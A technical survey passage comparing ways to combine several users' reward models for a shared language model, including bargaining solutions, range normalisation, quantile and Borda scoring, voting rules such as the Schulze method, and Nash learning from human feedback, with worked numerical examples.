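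A small change to the running example shows the violation. If users 2 and 3 are merged into one party, the Nash rule gives 5/6 B and 1/6 A, and the pair's gain is 11/12, or about 0.92. Suppose the developer then improves A so that the pair's reward from it rises from 1.5 to 1.8, while user 1 still gets 20. For any positive gain to user 1, the pair could now gain more than before. But the Nash rule now gives 14/15 of the improved A and 1/15 C, and the pair's gain falls to 0.88.

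This happens because the improvement changes the rate at which the two parties can trade. Before it, taking one point from user 1 gave the pair about 0.083 points. Afterwards it gives them only 0.06, so maximising the product favours user 1 more. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead raises the pair's gain from 1.03 to 1.14.

No scale-invariant, efficient and symmetric rule can satisfy both contraction consistency and monotonicity, because adding either condition to those three leaves only one rule, and the two rules differ. Monotonicity is attractive for a developer who keeps improving policies, since it would be hard to explain to users why an improvement made for them left them worse off. But even under a monotonic rule, the second party can lose from such an improvement if it also raises the first party's best gain.

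With three or more users, requiring equal fractions can waste gains. Suppose two users disagree about whether responses should be formal, and a third is equally happy with either style. An even lottery can give the first two half of their best gain and the third all of it. Equal fractions would mean deliberately serving the third user worse. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, adapts the rule to such cases by making the lowest fraction as large as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, so the third user keeps the full gain. The adapted rule is still scale-invariant, and removing unchosen policies doesn't change the result as long as each user's best gain stays the same.

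### Putting every user on a scale from 0 to 1

Range normalisation drops the separate baseline and uses each user's worst policy instead:

uᵢ(π) = (Vᵢ(π) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

Every user's worst policy now scores 0 and their best scores 1. The developer can maximise either the sum of the scores or the lowest score. Maximising the sum is called relative utilitarianism. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms.

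| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | **0.5** |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** | 0 |

C has the highest sum, even though it is user 1's worst policy, and B has the highest minimum. If the developer can use lotteries, the highest possible minimum is 7/12, which comes from choosing B with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6. This lottery is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when each user's worst policy is the baseline.

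The sum is easier to train on than the Nash rule because its weights are fixed. It divides user 1's rewards by 20 and the others' by 2, so one point for user 2 always counts as much as ten points for user 1. The developer can calculate these weights before training and then maximise an ordinary weighted sum with the usual KL penalty, whereas the Nash weights depend on the gains under the final policy.

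Dhillon and Mertens start from the argument that evidence about who prefers x to y more strongly has to come from how people compare x and y with other options. Arrow's independence condition rules out using such evidence. Their main change is to drop the part of the condition that makes the collective ranking ignore variations in how strong people's preferences are.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule with a shorter argument. They begin with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries, and the collective preference, follow expected utility. If the collective preference also respects unanimous preferences, it must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

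Karni and Weymark then measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. User 1 considers B as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, so moving from B to A is worth 0.3, the same as shifting 30 percentage points of probability from their worst policy to their best. Under the impartiality axiom, if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent, society must be indifferent too. In a weighted sum, the two preferences cancel only if the two people's weights are equal, so applying the axiom to every pair makes all the weights equal.

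The proof requires that, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Users 2 and 3 don't meet this condition because they want exactly the same things, so the theorem doesn't settle whether they should count once or twice. If the developer merges them into one party, the sums become 1.25 for A, 1.2 for B and 1 for C, so A wins instead of C. Dhillon and Mertens need a continuity axiom here. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that without it, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences.

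### A policy that nobody would choose

Suppose a new policy G gives user 1 a reward of 0 and users 2 and 3 −7 each. All three users prefer R to G, so no sensible rule would pick G. But adding G to the menu widens the range for users 2 and 3 from 2 points to 10 and leaves user 1's range at 20.

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sum with G on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
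| A | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | **2.7** |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A now beats C. Users 2 and 3 lose influence over the choice among A, B and C because they dislike the new option. The differences between the original three haven't changed for them, but each point now counts for a fifth as much. The range minimum's choice also changes to A, from B, because A's 0.85 is higher than B's 0.7.

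Börgers and Choo's axioms don't exclude this. Their invariance condition resembles Arrow's independence but is much weaker, because an option counts as irrelevant only if everyone agrees that it is equivalent to some lottery over the remaining options. No lottery over R, A, B and C is as bad as G for user 2, so G is never irrelevant in this sense.

With R as the baseline, G has no effect on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because no one's best gain depends on a lottery that includes G. The rule does respond to very good policies, but in the opposite direction from the range sum, because equalising fractions gives more to a user with a larger range, while adding fractions makes each of that user's points count for less. Removing A lowers user 1's best reward from 20 to 14. This hurts user 1 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, as shown above. Under the range sum, user 1's smaller range makes each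 of their points count for more, and B rises to a tie with C at 2.

Errors in the reward models have similar effects. If a policy exploits user 1's reward model and appears to earn 30 points instead of 20, user 1's weight in the range sum falls by a third in every comparison, including comparisons between policies that the model scores correctly.

One remedy is to set the ends of the scale with two fixed reference policies, which the developer keeps when the menu changes. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the method as giving a "good" option a utility of one and a "bad" option a utility of zero, and notes that these are generally the best and the worst. A developer could use the reference policies instead, provided that every user prefers the same one of the two. Adding G would then have no effect. But the choice of reference policies would still affect the result, since dividing by the gains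 from R to B favoured C earlier, while dividing by the gains from R to an even mixture of A and C favoured A.

### Equal standing or equal welfare

Range normalisation treats the distance from each user's worst policy to their best as equally important. Suppose C gives user 1 dangerous advice about medication, while users 2 and 3 just enjoy its tone. The range sum still picks C. Multiplying all of user 1's rewards by a thousand to reflect the danger would leave every score in the table unchanged. The minimum picks B, which happens to protect user 1, but it would also pick B if user 1's complaint were trivial and the scores were the same.

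Users who hardly care which policy is chosen are a particular problem. Alamdari and colleagues leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies, since their range is zero and the formula divides by the range. But a reward model fitted to a limited number of choices will rarely give every policy exactly the same score, even for an indifferent user. If chance produces differences of 0.01 points, range normalisation stretches them to the full scale, and noise gets as much weight as another user's firm preferences. Ordinal rules have the same problem, because even differences this small produce a complete ranking.

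Karni and Weymark defend the scale as a normative judgement, not as a measurement of welfare. It treats people as having the same capacity for well-being, even if their capacities differ. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle, not on scientific proof. They suggest that even if an objective measure of welfare existed, using it might be unattractive because it would give more weight to people with a greater capacity for well-being.

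This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the rule mismeasures welfare. Elections give each voter one vote without assuming that the result matters equally to everyone, and a developer with no evidence about users' stakes could likewise give each user equal weight. The answer is less convincing when the developer has such evidence, as in the medication case, because the rule doesn't use it.

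Equal standing also doesn't require this scale. Giving every user's rewards the same variance would treat users just as equally and might pick a different policy. Karni and Weymark accept that strength of preference can be measured in more than one way, and they call their own arguments for using probabilities contentious. The principle supports giving every user a scale of the same length, but it doesn't justify using a policy that nobody would choose as one end of that scale.

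## Ranks and quantiles against a reference distribution

Range normalisation measures each user's rewards against two policies, so one terrible option can change everybody's weight. A quantile measures a response against a whole distribution of other responses. The quantile transform replaces user i's reward for a response y to a prompt x with

qᵢ(x, y) = P(rᵢ(x, y′) ≤ rᵢ(x, y)), where y′ is a random response from the reference policy

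The quantile of a response y to a prompt x is the share of the reference policy's responses to x that score no higher than y under a given user's reward model. A quantile of 0.9 means that y scores at least as high as 90% of those responses. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) describes the same quantity as a win rate against the reference policy.

Applying any increasing function to a user's rewards leaves every quantile unchanged, because the function preserves the order of each pair of responses. Such functions include multiplying by ten, adding a constant, and, for positive rewards, squaring or taking logarithms. The function can differ from one prompt to the next. The Nash and range rules are invariant to fewer of these changes. In the pie example, the Nash rule gave less to the agent whose utility was the square root of its share than to the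 agent whose utility was the share itself. Both utilities put all slices in the same order, so quantiles treat the two agents alike. If the reference distribution is uniform over all splits, maximizing the lower of the two agents' quantiles gives each agent half.

Converting rewards to quantiles discards the relative sizes of the gaps between a user's rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equally often, and a user's rewards for them are 0, 1 and 10. The quantiles are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the step from 0 to 1 counts as much as the step from 1 to 10. A policy that always gives the middle response has the same average quantile as one that picks the worst or the best with equal probability, although the user's expected reward is 1 under the first policy and 5 under the second. Training on quantiles can therefore change which policy scores highest even when there is only one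 user.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the lowest

A developer can combine the users' quantiles in several ways, and each has a simple meaning in terms of random draws:

- The average is the probability that a random user finds y at least as good as a random reference response.
- The product is the probability that every user does so, when each of them compares y with a separate random response.
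- The minimum is the win rate of the user whom y serves worst relative to the reference policy.

The average is a Borda score. In the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins. Here the options are the reference policy's responses, weighted by how often it gives them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the average is a Borda score for the case where all options have equal weight.

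The four-policy example lists only expected rewards, which don't determine the quantiles of individual responses. To show the arithmetic, we treat each policy as a single response and give all four equal weight in the reference distribution. A user's quantile for a policy is then the number of points the user gives that policy, plus one, divided by four.

| Policy | User 1's points | User 2's points | User 3's points | Sum of points | Product of quantiles | Lowest points |
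|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | **6** | **0.42** | **2** |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | **6** | 0.25 | 0 |

B and C tie on the sum. B wins on the product and on the minimum, because no user ranks it below second place.

### What a pooled reward model already does

A developer who only wants the sum may not need separate reward models at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model, fitted to everybody's choices together, orders the responses by their Borda scores. At the best fit, no small change to any one response's reward û(a) can improve the fit. Apart from a penalty term, this means that for every response a,

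average over b of P(a preferred to b) = average over b of σ(û(a) − û(b))

The left side is a's Borda score in the data. The right side is the same increasing function of û(a) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists, adds a multiple of û(a) to the right side. This term also increases with û(a), so the order stays the same.

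The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues prove a version for pairs drawn from another distribution, where the result is the Borda score against that distribution. So if a developer samples both responses from the reference policy and asks every user equally often, and the users choose without error, the pooled model orders responses exactly as the sum of quantiles does.

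This explains why pooling couldn't identify the compromise, B, in Zhong and colleagues' example. The two halves of the population have opposite rankings, so all three options have the same Borda score. The minimum and the product both pick B, but calculating them requires knowing which user made which choice.

The assumption about the reward model rarely holds, since a neural network scores all responses with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. The pooled fit can then rank one response above another that every annotator prefers, because it uses the same few weights to explain all the other comparisons. Adding quantiles can't produce this reversal if every user's own model ranks the pair correctly. (The separate models may have errors of their own.)

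Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated choices among options numbered from 0 to 1. Option *a* has utility *a* if *a* is below 0.8. Otherwise, its utility is either 2*a* or zero, with equal probability, depending on a variable missing from the data, such as the user's type. Each option's average utility therefore equals its number, and option 1 is best. The Borda score reaches its maximum of 0.9 just below option 0.8, then drops to 0.45 at option 0.8 because half the users rank all options from 0.8 upwards at the bottom. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores rather than average utility.

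Another test used real data in which two objectives stand in for two users. Annotators picked the more helpful response in one half of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other. The test used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for a pooled model. A second kind of pooled model gave each response a range of scores to reflect disagreement in the data. Its rate was 32.1% when responses were judged by the middle of the range and 13.4% when they were judged by the bottom, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This is some evidence for protecting the worst-served party, although the method uses the low end of fitted scores rather than the lowest quantile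 of any user.

### True ranks and noisy win probabilities

The quantile transform counts each comparison as 0 or 1 depending on which reward is higher, so an average of these win rates is scale-invariant. But people don't always choose the response with the higher reward. An average of choice probabilities accounts for this by using σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which depends on the size of the reward gap. When the gap falls from 1 to 0.5, the win probability falls from 0.73 to 0.62. A user whose rewards shrink therefore loses some influence, though not in proportion.

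The table below repeats the Borda count with win probabilities in place of points.

| Policy | True ranks | Win probabilities | Win probabilities, user 1's rewards divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| A | 5 | **5.36** | 4.72 |
| B | **6** | 5.25 | 5.13 |
| C | **6** | 4.88 | **5.58** |

With win probabilities, dividing user 1's rewards by ten changes the winner from A to C, as it does with the plain sum of rewards. The division reduces the difference between A and C in user 1's scores by only 45%, compared with 90% for the plain sum. At very large reward scales, the win probabilities approach true ranks, and at very small scales they are nearly proportional to the rewards.

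In an example from Shirali and colleagues, the Borda ranking changes with the noise level and with how comparisons are sampled. One type of user has rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses, and an equally common type has 3, 9 and 4. If all comparisons are equally likely, the first response has a higher Borda score than the second, but doubling the noise level reverses their order. When the third response makes up 2% of the candidates, the second beats the first, but at 4% the first beats the second. Under true ranks, all three responses tie whatever the noise level and the sampling, because the two types rank them in exactly opposite orders.

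The pooled model learns from people's actual choices, so it follows the noisy version. Aouad and colleagues calculate each user's weight in this model, assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features and that feature differences are normally distributed. The weight is the average variance of the user's choices, so the pooled fit gives less weight to people who choose consistently. Even the most consistent users keep some influence, because influence is the weight times the size of the rewards. As the rewards grow, the weight shrinks at the same rate, and the product approaches a constant above zero. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that these users are ignored in the limit. In their model, a user whose reward gaps have a standard deviation of 10 has about 1.9 times as much influence on the fit as one whose gaps have a standard deviation of 1.

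Poddar and colleagues' rescaled reward, the average probability that the user prefers a response to the others, is also of the noisy kind. A developer who wants true ranks needs to fit each user's rewards first and then score each comparison as 0 or 1. This removes the scale completely, but it brings back the problem of nearly indifferent users, because a fitted gap of 0.01 counts as a full step in rank even though it gives a win probability of only 0.5025. The noisy version therefore reduces the effect of estimation errors but gives consistent users more weight.

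### Training on win rates

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) propose Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that a random person prefers the policy's response to one drawn from a fixed distribution μ, minus the usual KL penalty. Shirali and colleagues point out that IPO uses the Borda score itself as the reward, whereas the pooled reward model only ranks responses in the same order as the Borda score. If μ is the reference policy and people choose without error, IPO maximises the average of the users' quantiles.

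IPO was meant to prevent overfitting. When everyone in the data prefers one response to a second, the Bradley–Terry gap between them is infinite, so the best policy under that reward never gives the second, however large β is. With only a few comparisons, the data can easily be unanimous by chance, even if only 80% of people prefer the first response. IPO's reward always lies between 0 and 1. If μ gives both responses equally often, their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. With β = 1 and a reference policy that is also evenly split, the trained policy gives the first response 62% of the time. A bounded reward is equally useful with several users, since no user can dominate the total through an unlimited fitted gap.

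IPO works with anonymous choices from a pool of people, whereas Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) applies the quantile transform explicitly to the scores of an existing reward model. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) designed QRPO because the normalising factor Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is hard to estimate. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and rare responses with very high rewards dominate it. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take around 10⁴⁰ samples.

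Quantiles remove the need for an estimate. If no two responses have the same reward, exactly 30% of the reference policy's responses have quantiles up to 0.3, 60% have quantiles up to 0.6, and so on. The quantiles are therefore spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like, and

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

for every prompt. QRPO trains the policy so that β · log(π/π_ref) for each response comes as close as possible to q − β · log Z. With β = 0.1, β · log Z is about 0.77. Training then raises the probability of responses above the 77th percentile of the reference policy and lowers the probability of the rest. The same value of β also means the same thing for any reward model, because the scale of the rewards no longer matters.

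Matrenok and colleagues tested QRPO on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using two chat datasets and one reward model. They compared it with three established methods (DPO, REBEL and SimPO) and trained 225 models for each method. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with QRPO on one dataset had a length-corrected win rate of 50.6%, against 49.2% for the next best method. On the other dataset, the figures were 49.8% and 47.0%. With the smaller model, QRPO was slightly ahead on one dataset and level with two of the three established methods on the other. On programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that the code passes, QRPO reached 32.7% and DPO 30.2%.

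These results show that a policy can learn well from quantiles. But QRPO was built for one reward, so the results don't measure how well quantiles combine the rewards of different people.

QRPO's formula for Z requires uniformly distributed quantiles, but the average of several users' quantiles usually isn't uniform. For example, if two users rank all responses in opposite orders, every response has the same average quantile. A developer could restore the uniform distribution by ranking the responses by their average and applying the quantile transform again, but this would stretch small differences in the average over the whole range from 0 to 1.

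The other difficulty is estimation. QRPO estimates quantiles by sampling between 1 and 20 responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and the best chat models used only 1 or 3. With a single sample, every estimated quantile is either 0 or 1. The mean of these estimates across users is still correct on average, and so is their product if each user gets a separate sample, but their minimum tends to be too low. For example, if two users both have a true quantile of 0.5 and the samples are separate, the lower estimate is 1 only when both users prefer the response to their sample. This happens a quarter of the time, so the minimum averages 0.25 instead of 0.5. Training on the minimum therefore needs many more samples, or it will underrate responses that have middling quantiles for several users.

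### Near-copies

A Borda score depends on which responses are in the reference distribution, including responses that nobody would choose. In the four-policy example, suppose the developer adds a copy of B that is slightly worse for every user. Every user gives B one more point for ranking above the copy, and users 2 and 3 also give C one more point. B wins with 9 points against 8 for C. If the developer adds a slightly worse copy of C instead, C gains a point from every user, while B gains one only from user 1. C wins with 9 points against 7.

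The copy of C also affects the product of quantiles, raising C's to 0.4 and lowering B's to 0.29, because user 1 now has something to rank below C. The minimum still picks B after one copy, but with three slightly worse copies of C, C's lowest score is 3 points and B's is 2, so C wins.

Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, with a synonym swapped, the order changed or a sentence added. The number of versions in a sample depends more on the model than on anyone's preferences. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes the learned rewards. They prove that the standard pooled fit lacks this property.

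Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. A response in a crowded region gets a small weight, so ten versions of one answer together count about as much as one. Procaccia and colleagues tested this with answers to a single prompt, using language models as annotators and adding near-copies to one of two datasets. The copies changed the standard model's rewards significantly more than the weighted model's. Halpern and colleagues caution that the guarantee depends on the chosen measure of similarity. That measure determines, for example, whether a polite refusal and a blunt one count as versions of the same answer.

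The guarantee also requires that similar responses have similar choice probabilities. This is reasonable for noisy choices, where a comparison between near-copies is close to a coin toss, but it fails for true ranks. If B and its slightly worse copy share B's original weight, B still beats C, because every user ranks B above the copy and ranks count even the smallest difference in full. Treating near-copies as ties, in addition to splitting the weight, restores the original tie between B and C. The developer can identify near-copies from their text, so the correction doesn't make the rule depend on the scale of the rewards.

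### How the reference distribution sets the exchange rate

The four-policy example has a simple formula for the effect of the reference distribution. Let w_R, w_B and w_C be the weights of R, B and C, and count ties as half. The sum of quantiles then puts B above C exactly when

w_R > (w_B + w_C) / 2

and B always beats A. R matters because user 1 ranks it between B and C, while the other two users rank it below both. Each R-like response in the distribution therefore widens the distance between B and C for user 1 only. With equal weights, the two sides are equal, which is why B and C tie. A developer who adds more R-like responses makes user 1's objection to C count for more, although no user's opinion has changed.

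When responses vary continuously, a small improvement in reward raises a user's quantile by the size of the improvement times the density of reference responses around it. For rewards on a bell curve with standard deviation s, this rate is about 0.4/s per point in the middle and 0.054/s two standard deviations above. Multiplying the user's rewards by ten makes both the improvement and s ten times as large, so the change in quantile stays the same. But the same improvement counts for much more where many reference responses have similar rewards than where few do.

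Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda scores give less weight to extreme utilities. In their example, a company trains an assistant for students applying to college. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, but a few need the information to afford college. The pooled reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this reduced weight can also be an advantage, since a policy that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

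Quantiles can also give too little weight to the preferences of users with unusual tastes. Suppose user 3 wants answers in a dialect that appears in only 1% of the reference policy's responses, and prefers any answer in the dialect to any answer outside it. Every dialect answer then has a quantile of at least 0.99 for user 3, so the best and worst differ by at most 0.01. If user 1 cares about formality, which varies widely in the reference responses, a slight change in formality can outweigh the difference between a correct and an incorrect dialect answer.

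Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that quantiles carry less information once the model becomes much better than the reference policy. In the four-policy example, if the reference distribution consisted entirely of R, A and B would both get the top score from all three users, so the quantiles couldn't separate them. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds and replacing the reference policy each round. With several users, each replacement also changes the exchange rate between them.

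Survey data suggest that the sensitivity to the reference distribution isn't limited to invented examples. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for the four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", for groups of different political leanings. With equal weights on all answers, the Borda score put the third answer first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. Moving a fifth of the weight between answers changed the winner. (These scores use noisy win probabilities, so part of the effect may come from the noise model.)

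Halpern and colleagues report that critics say Borda scores favour bland options over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of different lengths. One type of user has rewards of 0, 1 and 4 for short, medium and long summaries, another has 4, 1 and 0, and a third has 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the highest Borda score but the lowest average reward. Calling this a mistake assumes that the third type's 1 is worth a quarter of the other types' 4. If each type's rewards were fitted separately, nobody would know whether that was true, and rescaling each type's rewards to the same range would also put medium summaries first.

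Quantiles also treat every prompt as equally important to every user. In the earlier example with prompts X and Y, the whole-policy Nash rule gave both users the answer they cared about more. On quantiles, each user has the same amount at stake on both prompts, so the sum ranks all policies equally. A developer who doesn't trust comparisons of rewards between prompts may accept this, since it also prevents an arbitrary factor on one prompt from affecting the result. (Taking quantiles over whole policies instead of responses avoids the problem, but requires expected rewards that are comparable across prompts.)

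The quantile rules have no explicit baseline, but the reference policy largely serves as one. Compared with itself, the reference policy has an average quantile of one half for every user. A new policy can increase the sum of quantiles across users while pushing some users below that level. A developer can add a floor of one half for each user, but this protects how often the user prefers the new responses to the reference responses, not the user's expected reward. A policy could be slightly better than the reference policy on 60% of prompts and give terrible answers on the other 40%, and the user would still be above the floor.

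## Voting on a short list of policies

Quantile rules compare a response with everything the reference policy might produce. A developer who has trained only a few candidate policies can instead hold an election among them:

1. Fix the menu, for example R, A, B and C.
2. Have every policy answer the same prompts, score the answers with each user's reward model, and average the scores.
3. Rank the policies by average score for each user. This ranking is the user's simulated ballot.
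4. Count the ballots.

Nobody has to vote in person. Any rule that uses only the ballots is ordinal and therefore scale-invariant.

The ballots can still be wrong. In the four-policy example, user 1's ballot is A, B, R, C, and users 2 and 3 both have C, B, A, R. Users 2 and 3 get only one point more from C than from B. Suppose each of their ballots independently has a 10% chance of reversing B and C because of estimation errors. B would then beat C in 19% of elections, because one wrong ballot is enough. With many users and a clear majority, independent errors tend to cancel, but errors that affect one kind of user don't.

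### Counting the ballots

Plurality elects the policy with the most first places. C wins with two, A has one, and B has none, although every user ranks it second.

Plurality counts only first choices. Suppose 40 users rank the policies A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. A wins on plurality, but 60 of the 100 users prefer B to A and 65 prefer B to C. A policy that, like B, beats every other policy in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. In the four-policy example, the Condorcet winner is C, which beats each of the others by two votes to one. User 1 gets 0 from C, compared with 4 from R.

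Some elections have no Condorcet winner. If user 2's reward for B rose from 2 to 3.5 and user 3's reward for A rose from 1.5 to 2.5, majorities would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) notes that no ranking can then agree with the majority on every pair.

The Schulze method resolves such cycles by comparing chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. Suppose four users rank the policies A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. A reaches C through B with a strength of 6, while C reaches A directly with a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A reaches B directly with a strength of 6, while B reaches A through C with a strength of 5. A therefore wins.

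Another approach, used in one of the baselines above, is to draw a user at random and adopt that user's favourite policy. Under this rule, a compromise that nobody ranks first never wins. In the four-policy example this excludes B, although a roughly even lottery between B and C would leave every user slightly better off than drawing a user at random.

A maximal lottery also randomises, but it uses the majorities. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives the definition. Let P(y, y′) be the share of users who prefer y to y′, counting ties as half. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

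E[P(y, y′)] ≥ 1/2, with y drawn from p and y′ drawn from q

At least one such lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In a cycle of three policies, each policy's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The nine users' margins are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 1 for C over A, so the lottery picks A with probability 5/9, B with probability 1/9 and C with probability 3/9.

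| Rule | Four-policy example | Nine users in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | C | A |
| Schulze method | C | A |
| Random user's favourite | 1/3 A, 2/3 C | 4/9 A, 3/9 B, 2/9 C |
| Maximal lottery | C | 5/9 A, 1/9 B, 3/9 C |

Merging users 2 and 3 into one party would change the result here too, because A, B and C would then tie at one vote each.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that people who disagree about a political question might all endorse, and uses simulated ballots to choose among them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a group, usually of five people, writes a short opinion. The system uses two fine-tuned versions of the same language model. One drafts group statements. The other, a "personalised reward model", predicts from a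 member's opinion how much that member would agree with a draft. The system then ranks the drafts for each member by predicted score and elects one by the Schulze method.

According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), each simulated election chooses among 16 drafts, and the members themselves then rank four of the winners. Both stages use the Schulze method. The members write critiques of the statement they elected, the system drafts revisions, and the members vote again.

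The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, one member was trained as a mediator and offered a bonus for writing a statement that beat the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, and the machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105. After adjusting for length, participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements.

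Group members also agreed more after deliberation. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. This gap grew by about eight percentage points, but didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. Agreement rose similarly in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

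Minorities had more influence than the majority count might suggest. They made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the Schulze method doesn't guarantee this influence. The drafts were attempts at compromise, and the extra weight appeared only after members had written critiques. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues for guarantees of minority influence that hold in every possible deliberation.

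An earlier system by Bakker and colleagues (2022) combined the predicted rewards using a welfare function. The functions ranged from the plain average to one that counts only the most dissenting participant, much like the family that Zhong and colleagues use. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) object that this approach relies on a questionable comparison of how strongly different people feel and may reward people who exaggerate.

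The Habermas Machine's scores all come from one model, so they are easier to compare than scores from separately fitted models, but a point may still not mean the same to two people. Rankings, however, don't record how strongly each member feels. If four of the five members slightly prefer a draft that the fifth finds intolerable, the draft wins, whereas a welfare function that counts only the most dissenting member could block it. Spang and Coeckelbergh take up this problem in *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, a letter to the journal that published the experiments.

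According to the follow-up, the simulated election accounts for most of the system's success in producing statements that groups endorsed. That finding covers the predicted rankings and the vote together, so it doesn't show that the Schulze method works better than another way of combining the predictions. The follow-up also warns that the reward model may predict rankings less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, and suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. A developer who simulates ballots for a shared language model could do the same, or let real users choose among the finalists.

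*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the autonomy that deliberation is meant to express. This is less of a problem for a shared policy, since the developer has to deploy one whether or not the users agree.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Pairwise voting rules don't require a complete ballot from each user. The Schulze method and maximal lotteries need only the share of users who prefer one option to another, and a developer can estimate these shares from pooled comparisons. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy

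π\* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The formula describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to beat the other's. At the equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy. The equilibrium policy is exactly a maximal lottery over responses, although a KL penalty in training makes it approximate.

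In each round of training, the current policy generates one response and an opponent generates another. The reward is the preference model's estimated probability that the first response wins. In the Nash-MD version, the opponent is a mixture of the current and initial policies, so it changes during training. This changing opponent leads to a maximal lottery. Identity Preference Optimisation uses a fixed opponent and therefore ends up with Borda scores.

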